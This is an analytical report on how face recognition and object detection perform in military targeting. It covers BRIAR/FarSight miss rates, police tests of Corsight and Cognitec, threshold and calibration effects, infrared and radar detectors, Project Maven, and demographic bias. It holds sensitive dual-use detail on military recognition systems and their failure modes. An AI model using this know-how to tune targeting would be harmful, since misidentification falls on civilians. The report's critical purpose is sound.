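Early deep networks performed poorly on drone footage. Nguyen and colleagues cite one whose accuracy fell from 99.13% on web portraits to 16.78% on drone video of people who cooperated, and to 4.95% on covert drone video. In 2021 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range) to improve on this. Aykac and colleagues, who evaluated the programme's systems, list counterterrorism and protecting military forces among the intended uses.

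BRIAR's researchers film volunteers from up to 1,000 metres away and at angles of up to 50°, using ground cameras, masts, rooftops and drones. They filmed in Tennessee in late summer and near Chicago in January, when cold and snow damaged some equipment. The volunteers wear different clothes in the stored pictures and the outdoor video, so that software can't identify them by their clothing. The optical conditions are realistic, but the behaviour is less so, because most of the outdoor video shows one consenting person standing or walking in a marked square 10 metres wide.

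Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, describe FarSight, a system that four US universities developed under the programme. FarSight finds and tracks each person, tries to undo the effects of turbulence on the face, and computes separate scores for face, gait (the way a person walks) and body shape. It then combines the scores, giving more weight to those from better pictures. The team tested it on long-range, elevated and drone video of 424 people. These were its miss rates at an FPIR of 1%:

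| What the system used | Face visible | Face hidden or too small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Combining the three helps a good deal, but FarSight still missed almost half the people whose faces were visible, meaning their heads were at least 20 pixels high. An earlier version missed 79.2% of such people, so the system has improved quickly and newer ones may do better.

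Much of the difficulty lies in rejecting people who are not in the gallery. With the face visible, FarSight placed the right person among its top 20 candidates 95.5% of the time when that person was certain to be in the gallery. It missed the right person 44.9% of the time when it also had to keep false positives to 1%. Such a system could be very useful to an analyst who can check 20 faces, but the 44.9% miss rate is the relevant figure for an autonomous weapon.

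Correcting the images for turbulence helped only slightly. On a smaller test, FarSight's face recognition missed 52.4% of people without restoration and 49.9% with the best version of it. Liu and colleagues warn that restoration can invent facial features or add false detail, which could make a picture look better to an operator but less reliable for identifying the person.

FarSight missed 32% in NIST's test, compared with 44.9% in the team's own test, both at an FPIR of 1%. In NIST's test, another BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. NIST and the FarSight team used the same long-range and drone video, so differences in the stored pictures probably explain much of the gap between FarSight's two results. NIST's gallery included high-quality pictures similar to mugshots, and NIST enrolled one frontal photograph per person. The team's gallery drew on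 more varied stills and video, which Liu and colleagues consider closer to real conditions. NIST's gallery was also smaller, averaging about 560 people compared with about 880, which left fewer chances of a false match.

NIST's evaluation excluded gait and body shape. If FarSight used only faces in that evaluation, the gallery mattered even more than these totals suggest, because its face recognition missed 57.1% in the team's own test. An army with custody photographs of the people it is looking for might get results closer to NIST's, but the team's own figures are a better guide if it has only a few frames from a propaganda video.

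Even the better result, a miss rate of 32% at an FPIR of 1%, would be poor for targeting. At those rates, about 94% of the matches were wrong in the earlier example of 100,000 people, 100 of them listed. There is also little evidence on drones in particular. In the evaluation by Aykac and colleagues, the drone test had 238 samples from 44 people, while the turbulence test had 3,272 samples from 232. FarSight's published miss rates combine drone video with video from masts and distant ground cameras, so they don't measure its performance from a drone alone.

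### How poor images lead to false matches

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found that blurry pictures mostly produced fewer false matches. They used a network to generate realistic faces of people who do not exist, which let them degrade thousands of pictures in a controlled way. In each of 256 rounds, they searched for 167 faces in a gallery of 167, where only 83 of the faces they searched for had a counterpart. They changed one property at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution. The recognition software was ArcFace, a widely used open-source network, set to the threshold its developers recommend.

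Misses rose as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality and generally fell as the images got worse. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that poor quality lowers all similarity scores, including those between strangers, so fewer strangers reach a fixed threshold. However, low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false positives. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate.

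The experiment tested only one algorithm, and each damaged picture was an edited copy of the stored one, so the person had not aged or changed expression. Misses would probably be more common in real use. The stored pictures were also all sharp, whereas an army's may be as poor as its drone footage.

At a fixed threshold, poor images mostly cause misses. The danger to bystanders comes when operators lower the threshold because the system finds hardly anyone. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows the effect of doing so. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran software from the Israeli firm Corsight on recorded street video with a very large watch list of about 180,000 pictures.

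| Threshold | Listed people found | FPIR | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |

With the threshold lowered from 60 to 45, the system found about 7 more listed people in every 100 passes, but the number of false alerts rose from 2 to 48. The laboratory estimates that the FPIR doubles with roughly every 3.5-point reduction in the threshold. An operator who lowered it by 14 points to recover distant faces would therefore get about 16 times as many false matches among people who appear clearly on camera. Distant strangers would be less affected because their scores have fallen too, so the extra false matches would mainly involve bystanders near the camera, whose pictures are good enough to look convincing.

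Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force chose a threshold for its Corsight software. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 unless there was an exceptional operational need to find more people. He also saw no case for going above 55, because the system would then miss dangerous offenders. An armed force looking for an enemy commander could easily regard every mission as an exceptional need and so justify a threshold below 50.

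### The same software in recorded video and in Chelmsford

Essex Police also commissioned a field test from the University of Cambridge. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past working cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the watch list. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the threshold as 55. At the same setting, the National Physical Laboratory had found a correct identification rate of 89% on recorded video. The miss rate in Chelmsford was therefore nearly 50%, more than four times the rate of about 11% on the recorded video.

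The recorded test took place under favourable conditions. The laboratory used video of 401 people walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, and compared their faces with custody-style photographs from the same day. The weather was bright and sunny, and the organisers had told people to walk normally but not to look down at their phones. Even so, the share of people found ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the day and place, a difference the laboratory judged too large to be chance.

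Essex Police say both studies show that environmental conditions affect how well the software finds people. That is plausible, but the force does not say how much of the gap they explain. The software may also have changed. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* dates the Cambridge research to the first half of 2025, months before the laboratory reported, and Essex Police say the vendor has since worked on improvements.

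Neither study found that the software often flagged people who were not on the list. This fits the results for synthetic faces, where worse conditions at a fixed threshold mainly caused misses. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force paused its use of the system, last deployed on 26 August 2025, because the Cambridge results also differed between groups of people. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Corsight later announced that they had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. As in London, the count of false matches does not include listed people whom the system missed.

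The Essex Data Ethics Committee, an independent body that advises the county's public services, told the force to use both studies rather than favour one. A buyer would therefore have to plan for a miss rate between about 11% and 50%, even on streets in the same country, and the rate on a battlefield could easily fall outside that range.

### Why a confidence score stops being reliable

Some systems convert the similarity score into a percentage, so that an operator reads "99%" next to a match. The percentage is calibrated if, for example, 99 in 100 matches marked "99%" are correct. To calibrate a system, developers collect scores for people whose identities they know and fit a curve that gives the share of correct matches at each score. The system then uses this curve to convert scores for new images into percentages.

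Two quantities determine the correct percentage. One is the base rate b. The other is how much more often listed people produce a score s by matching their own pictures than strangers produce it by accident. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds that the match is correct = [b / (1 − b)] × [p(s | listed) / p(s | stranger)]

Suppose half the people in the developers' data are on the list, and a score of 0.70 is 99 times as common among listed people as among strangers. The odds that a match with this score is correct are then 99 to 1, and the software correctly displays 99%. If an army uses the software over a town where one person in 1,000 is on the list, the odds for the same score fall to 99 to 999, so only about 9% of such matches are correct. If haze and distance also make the score only 10 times as common among listed people, about 1% are correct. The software still displays 99% because it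 converts scores to percentages using the developers' data.

An operator can't reliably tell by looking at an image whether a network can recognise the face in it. Tu and colleagues found that ordinary measures of visual quality predict this poorly. A network can recognise some blurred faces and fail to recognise some clear ones.

Tu and colleagues' solution is a second network that predicts, for each frame, whether the person looks more like their own stored pictures than like anyone else's. The system drops frames that fail this check and gives more weight to the most recognisable ones. On long-range video, the web-trained network accepted 8.5% of true matches without this step and 59.8% with it. However, the second network had been trained on other footage from the same programme, so the test conditions were similar to those in its training data.

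Another test of the method used security video from new places, with whole bodies instead of faces. The second network's check was still useful at the harder of two sites, where 60% of the frames it accepted resembled the right person most, compared with 19% of those it rejected. But the other 40% of accepted frames looked more like someone else.

Developers can recalibrate a system if they have labelled images from the new conditions. An army could film its own soldiers from its drones at several distances, much as British Transport Police send volunteers past their cameras. This would help correct for the lens, atmospheric conditions and the angle, but it would not show how many listed people are in a particular town or whether one of them has stopped fighting.

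## Recognising fighters, weapons and vehicles without a face

Most weapons with automatic targeting look for a category of object, such as tanks or warships, and do not need to identify individuals. Software can also look for a category of people. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) gives the example of a weapon that targets everyone who wears glasses. Object detectors are the software that finds such categories in images. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that vision networks can pick out weapons, soldiers and tanks in live sensor feeds.

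### How an object detector works

A detector on a drone or missile processes video one frame at a time. It often shrinks each frame to a fixed size, such as 640 by 640 pixels, before passing it to a neural network. The network returns boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for every class its developers trained it to find. A box around a truck might score 0.83 for "vehicle" and 0.02 for "person". The software discards boxes whose highest score, called the confidence, falls below a threshold. If several of the remaining boxes cover the same truck, it keeps the one with the highest confidence.

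A detector can only assign the classes it was trained on. If those are "tank" and "truck", it has to label a combine harvester as one of them or leave it unlabelled. Its confidence score, like a face recognition score, is not a probability.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It predicts where each object should appear next and attaches the box that fits best. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson says that the first detectors of Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in drone video and other images, assessed every frame separately. She says this made detections flicker on and off, which distracted the operators so much that they soon stopped using the software. A tracker can bridge a few missed frames, and a missile can steer by the track. But the tracker can also carry a wrong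 label forward, or jump from a truck to the car overtaking it.

The objects may be tiny in the image. If 640 pixels span 64 metres of ground, each pixel covers 10 centimetres. A 7-metre tank is then 70 pixels long. A standing man seen from the side is about 17 pixels tall, and his rifle is about 9 pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover together:

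overlap = shared area / combined area

Suppose a tank is 9.5 metres long with its gun barrel and 7 metres without it. If the detector's box leaves out the barrel but is otherwise perfect, the overlap is 7 / 9.5, or 0.74. That counts as a correct detection if the researchers require an overlap of 0.5, and as an error if they require 0.75.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with average precision (AP). They gradually lower the confidence threshold so that the detector finds more of the real objects, and average its precision along the way. Mean average precision (mAP) also averages over classes, and often over several overlap requirements. A perfect detector scores 100 on either measure, but a score of 30 does not mean that the detector finds 30% of the objects.

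### Infrared and radar

An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night and can reveal a camouflaged vehicle. However, the same truck can look different from one hour to the next. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) lists engine heat, thermal reflections, earlier weather and how materials hold heat among the causes. A truck that has just arrived has a bright bonnet, while one that has stood in the cold all night may be about as bright as the ground. Colours and lettering mostly disappear, so a red cross painted on an ambulance may not show.

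Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works in darkness and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, divides the task into detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which determines what they are. A tank appears as a cluster of bright spots where its metal corners reflect the beam. The pattern changes with the viewing angle because different corners reflect the beam. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds that the pattern also depends on the radar itself and on the target's surroundings.

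### Tests in new places and with new sensors

European defence companies and research institutes tested ready-made detectors on military footage that none of the detectors could have learned from (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The 80 videos showed people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks. Drones filmed some of the videos in France, and ground cameras filmed the rest in snowy Norway. The best detector reached an AP of 29.3% with a required overlap of 0.5. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels filmed from the air, which would include the man 17 pixels tall, no detector reached 10% on a stricter measure that averages over higher overlaps.

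Some of these errors would not matter in combat. Liezenga and colleagues found that detectors sometimes lost points for leaving out a tank's barrel, even though they had found the tank. But the test was too easy in one respect. It put tanks and family cars into one "vehicle" class, so a detector could get full marks without distinguishing a military vehicle from a civilian one.

Extra training on civilian drone images from Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it on the ground. One detector's average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on the drone footage and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on the ground footage. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors still need training on military images.

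Eker and colleagues measured how much such training helps with thermal images by training a vehicle detector on three sets of drone footage. It scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 63.3 on other images from the same sets. They then tested it on two unfamiliar sets, one of which resembled the training images. Drones had filmed the other from 5 to 20 metres up, much lower than in the training sets whose flight heights are known.

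| Images added to the training | Similar new set (mAP) | Low-altitude new set (mAP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs of the new scenes, turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Colour photographs, turned into artificial thermal images | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Real thermal images of the new scenes | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The grey photographs contain no heat information, yet they recovered a good part of the loss. The detector therefore had trouble with the new scenes and viewpoints, as well as with the way warm objects looked. This is fairly good news for an army that can photograph an area before it attacks, but an army that arrives somewhere new can expect only the performance shown in the first row.

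A third test involved detectors that look for flying drones in thermal images. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that on one dataset, 3% of detections were false when the detector had been trained on that dataset and 76% were false when it had been trained on others, although it was looking for the same kind of object.

Radar gives the clearest evidence of why this happens. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone or bare soil, then tested whether they could identify the same types at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Shaya also trained networks on images with either the vehicle or the background blanked out.

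| What the network saw | Correct in familiar places | Correct in new places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Accuracy in new places was 22.8%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In familiar places, a network could name three-quarters of the vehicles from the background alone, because it had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. In new places this misled it, and hiding the background improved its accuracy. The drop in accuracy between familiar and new places may be somewhat exaggerated, since images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical and the familiar test images probably include close copies of training images. This does not affect the 22.8% figure. A network that had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in new places, at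 16.8%.

The same shortcut works on MSTAR, a benchmark of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it. The network still scored 73.3% when everything was blanked out except a narrow frame of ground at the edge of each image. A 99% score on this benchmark therefore gives a buyer little evidence of how well the software recognises a T-72 tank.

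Accuracy also depends on viewing angle. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15° from the nearest one in the training images, accuracy averaged 57%. It fell to 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya then simulated an image library in which most vehicle types had images from the right angle but a few did not. When the nearest images of those few types were 45° away, the network recognised them only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from the right angle. It mostly mistook them for types that did have such images. An army's library is likely to have similar gaps, with many images of common military vehicles and few of local farm trucks.

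Each of Shaya's test images was small and contained one vehicle of a known type. A system in the field would also have to find the vehicle and recognise when it matches no type in its library.

New variants of a vehicle cause similar trouble. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes that targeting may require distinguishing between two Russian tanks, the T-72 and the T-90. Pierson adds that models quickly become obsolete without constant retraining as enemies modify their equipment. Pierson still considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. These views are compatible, because an analyst scanning satellite images for changes can tolerate many more errors than would be acceptable in guiding a missile.

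### Published accuracy figures for Project Maven

Most of the accuracy figures cited for Maven are old. Its first detector went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the detector identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into the trials. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, explained at the time that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He therefore stressed refining the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment, according to the account UAS Vision republished.

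Early results from Somalia appear much worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the detections were wrong. The two figures may not conflict, because "accuracy" can mean different things. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and bushes, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but about 56% of its detections are wrong.

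The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. Maven may have improved in the more than two years since, but the drop in snow is still relevant because it fits the pattern in the 2026 research.

Later official statements are less specific. NGA, which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that Maven had cut one targeting cell's work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). This measures speed, and a faster system with the same error rate makes more mistakes per day. According to MeriTalk, NGA has also accredited two image-analysis models,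 one of them within Maven, using formal criteria and a standard "model card". Outsiders could judge Maven much better if NGA published such a card with error rates for each type of terrain.

### What an image can show and what it cannot

A tank has a stable shape, and an enemy army's tank is normally a military objective whatever it is doing. Correctly identifying one therefore settles most of the legal question of whether it may be attacked, while correctly detecting a car or a person settles very little of it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in a 2019 US raid in Syria, Maven detected a real vehicle, but the men in it were farm labourers. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm.

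*Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (2023) places computer vision at the first level of a standard model of situational awareness, which is perceiving what is there. The higher levels are understanding the situation and predicting what will happen next. Admiral Whitworth made a similar point in May 2025, saying that "you need to have layers" of data to distinguish combatants from non-combatants (Defense One, 2025).

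Suppose a weapon's target profile is "person carrying a rifle". The table applies it to four people.

| Person | Fits the profile? | Lawful target? | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy soldier on patrol | yes | usually | membership of the enemy's armed forces |
| Farmer guarding livestock | yes | no | whether the farmer takes a direct part in the fighting |
| Police officer | yes | usually not | whether the police have joined the armed forces or the fighting |
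| Fighter surrendering with a rifle slung across the back | yes | no | whether the fighter has clearly shown an intention to surrender |

Even perfect recognition of rifles would not separate lawful targets from other people who carry them. If 1,000 people in a district carry rifles and 200 of them are lawful targets, 20% of the people a flawless rifle detector selected would be lawful targets, and more training images would not change that percentage.

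A narrower profile only partly helps. Requiring a uniform would exclude the farmer, but would still include the surrendering soldier and perhaps the police officer, and would miss fighters in civilian clothes. Requiring the person to be shooting at troops comes closer to the legal test for when civilians may be attacked, but a drone that arrives after the first shots may still be unable to tell who is attacking and who is defending a house against looters.

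Real detectors would add their own errors. At 9 pixels long, a rifle looks much like a hoe. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 demonstration of targeting software in which a company claimed its algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, while the video marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. The operator's display can make identification harder. Manson describes a choice between marking people on the screen with a box or with a blob, and the blob could cover a weapon on someone's shoulder.

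### Surrender and wounds

People surrender by raising their hands, showing a white flag or laying down their weapons. A detector could learn these signs, but it would have to follow them over time. A man may drop his rifle and raise his hands before the drone arrives, then lower them to help a wounded friend. A detector could also mistake a fighter lifting a sack onto a truck for one who is surrendering. Missing a real surrender is the worse error, because it would kill someone the law protects, while the mistake about the sack would only spare a fighter for a few seconds.

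Wounded people are even harder to recognise. A man lying motionless in a field may be unconscious, asleep or aiming a rifle. Conn and colleagues say testers of such a weapon should ask whether it can recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or out of action. Doing so may require several kinds of data. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps medics assess battlefield casualties by combining drone video of a person's posture with readings from body-worn sensors for heart rate, breathing and movement. An attacker has no such sensors on enemy soldiers and would have to rely on the video.

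Some researchers are more optimistic. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates the recognition of protected symbols, surrender and people out of action as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". As an easy case, it shows an ordinary detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Detecting a red cross would be a useful reason for a weapon to hold fire, but it helps only if nobody treats the absence of one as permission to attack, since most civilians do not display a red cross.

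*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes software that would learn to recognise people who are actively fighting and treat everyone else as protected. This default fits the rule that attackers must presume a person to be a civilian in case of doubt. The drawback for the attacker is that the weapon would also spare soldiers who are eating or driving, although the law allows attacks on them. The proposal still lacked training data, including a balanced set of combatants and non-combatants by day and by night.

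### Where the case for autonomy is strongest

Autonomous targeting makes the most sense against military machines in places without civilians. A warship at sea or an air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, so identifying it as a target does not require judging anyone's conduct. A radar can also be detected when it transmits, often with a signal that few civilian devices resemble. When a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, a person may be too slow to respond, which is why navies have relied on automatic guns for decades. Kraus mentions that the US military has worked on a drone that selects and fires at maritime targets.

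The share of detections that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common targets are among the objects observed. Suppose a detector finds 80% of warships and mistakes 1% of other ships for warships. If nine in ten ships in the area are warships, more than 99% of its detections are correct. In a strait where one ship in 20 is a warship, 81% are correct, and the rest are merchant ships, ferries or fishing boats. If only one in 1,000 is a warship, 7% are correct.

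The case therefore depends on knowing who is in the area for as long as the weapon is active. It also depends on error rates staying about the same in new conditions, but detectors for flying drones, which look for machines against the sky, can become much less accurate. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned in Popular Science that a weapon meant only for machines could still end up attacking people if it collected incomplete data. Even correct identification does not always protect civilians. If an army puts its radar on the roof of an apartment block, a missile that correctly identifies the radar can still kill the families below.

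### Models that combine vision and language

Ordinary detectors can recognise only the classes labelled in their training data. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so a user can search for "a man waving a white flag" without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. That could help detect rare events such as surrender.

The evidence so far on models that use language is mixed. Liezenga and colleagues tested YOLO-World, a detector that accepts written descriptions. Its best average precision (AP) was 27.1%, compared with 24.5% for the best ordinary detector in the same family. But YOLO-World had also learned from more data, and a detector that uses no language reached 29.3%. In Shaya's early tests on radar images, features from vision-language models, used without further training, performed well below networks trained for the task.

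Popular tests of these models can hide such weaknesses. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that these tests mainly assess reasoning and language, and neglect the ability to tell similar objects apart. A weapon would need that ability to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes robots that use vision-language models to assess wounds, partly because large labelled collections of casualty images are scarce. The team first tried a vision-language model alone, but its later system uses a separate image classifier for severe bleeding.

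The strongest general models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in these tests, so the results do not show what is possible now. Better models could well recognise white flags, raised hands and unusual vehicles more reliably, because the evidence is in the picture. The armed farmer is a different problem, because even a perfect description of the man, the rifle and the goats might not reveal whether he had planted a bomb on the road that morning.

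## Unequal error rates between groups of people

Most of the error rates given so far are averages over everyone in a test. A demographic differential is a difference in error rate between groups defined by age, sex, skin colour or region of birth. These differences can be very large. NIST gives the example of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics that, at a single threshold, wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

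### Why misses and false matches have different causes

Miss rates differ between groups mainly because of image quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives poor lighting as an example. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright street can underexpose a dark-skinned face, leaving less detail for the software to compare. Too much light overexposes fair skin, which also loses detail. A camera at a fixed height also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better photography removes much of the difference in miss rates, and NIST found only small gaps when people cooperated with the photographer.

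False match rates differ between groups even with perfect photographs, because the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups than in others. One possible cause is that the developer trained the network on too few faces from a group for it to learn the details that distinguish those faces.

A small shift in scores has a large effect on the number of false matches because only the most extreme scores for pairs of strangers reach the threshold. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.60. If pairs in one group average 0.10, about one in 3.5 million reaches the threshold. If pairs in another group average 0.20, about one in 32,000 does, which is 110 times as many.

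Critics have faulted NIST for testing on unrealistically good photographs. NIST replies that false match rates differ between groups even on good portraits, and that poor images may widen or narrow the gap depending on the algorithm. It accepts that poor images cause more misses, and that the increase can be larger for some groups than others. Drone footage is therefore likely to cause unequal miss rates in addition to any gap in false matches the algorithm already has.

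### What NIST has measured

For its 2019 report on demographics, NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images. According to the summary republished by Explore AI Ethics (2019), false positive rates were generally highest among East Asian and East and West African people and lowest among Eastern Europeans, and they differed by up to about 100-fold between countries. Women had more false positives than men, but this gap was smaller. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces, which supports the explanation that training data contributes to these differences.

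NIST now publishes standard measures for each algorithm it tests, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. One measure is the worst-to-best ratio, which is the highest group FMR divided by the lowest. For the Innovatrics algorithm, this ratio is at least 220, because the FMR is one in 72 for one group and one in 16,000 for another.

The worst-to-best ratio can depend on a single unusual group, so NIST also calculates regional ratios. Each is the typical FMR for people born in East Africa, East Asia or South Asia divided by the typical FMR for people born in Eastern Europe, averaged over both sexes and five age groups.

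Young men are the most relevant group for targeting. For men aged 20 to 35, a separate chart of the Innovatrics algorithm shows a false match rate of one in 24,000 for Poland, one in 1,550 for Ghana and one in 1,600 for Vietnam. The rate for Ghana is about 15 times the rate for Poland. This is much smaller than the worst-to-best ratio, but still large enough to make a tolerable false match rate intolerable.

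NIST also measures the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people. In its examples, the rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. For one algorithm, however, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A buyer can therefore avoid most of the gap by using these figures to choose an algorithm.

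Even these ratios depend on who is in the gallery. NIST's gallery held 27,994 women from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa, so a West African woman had fewer women from her own region to be confused with. Adjusted for these numbers, a 19-fold difference in the false positive identification rate (FPIR) means that the software confuses two West African women about 50 times as often as two Eastern European women.

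### The test of Britain's police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from an image such as security camera footage. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software they used, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The government published the results in December 2025.

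The table gives the overall miss rate and the FPIR for each group.

| Threshold | Misses, all groups | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

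At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is very uncertain because the rate for white people, 0.04%, has a standard error of the same size.

As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio between the error rates for Black and white people shrinks from over 100 to about 4, but the difference grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. The lower threshold would seem fairer if only the ratio were reported, although it wrongly flags half of the Black people searched for.

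At the strictest setting, 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it still missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, but only 83% of Black men.

Averages for an ethnic group can also mislead, because error rates can differ between men and women. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. For Asian men it was 5.3%. A force that searched mainly for men would get a very different FPIR from the ethnic group averages.

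The false positive identification rate (FPIR) also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. This is probably partly because half of the gallery's pictures showed people between 22 and 40. A list of suspected fighters would also consist mostly of young adults, so young civilians would be the most likely to be wrongly matched to someone on it.

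### How police forces got the stricter threshold reversed

UK police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

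The drop in leads doesn't show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost about 8% of the correct matches and removed false matches from a third of the searches for people who weren't in the gallery. Images from crimes are often much worse than the laboratory's, so the police probably lost a larger share of correct matches. But they would also have avoided many false ones, and the drop in leads includes both.

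The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the share of correct matches found at the police's threshold at over 99%. In the laboratory's test, the share was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. This suggests that police were using 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

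The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigator must check every potential match. It also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The APCC, which represents Britain's elected police commissioners, criticised the use of the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not known about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

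The people who chose the threshold in this case knew about the bias and had a setting that reduced it, but they abandoned that setting within about a month because it produced fewer results. A military headquarters under pressure to find targets would have the same incentive to accept the bias, and outsiders would be even less likely to find out.

### Group results from Chelmsford and London

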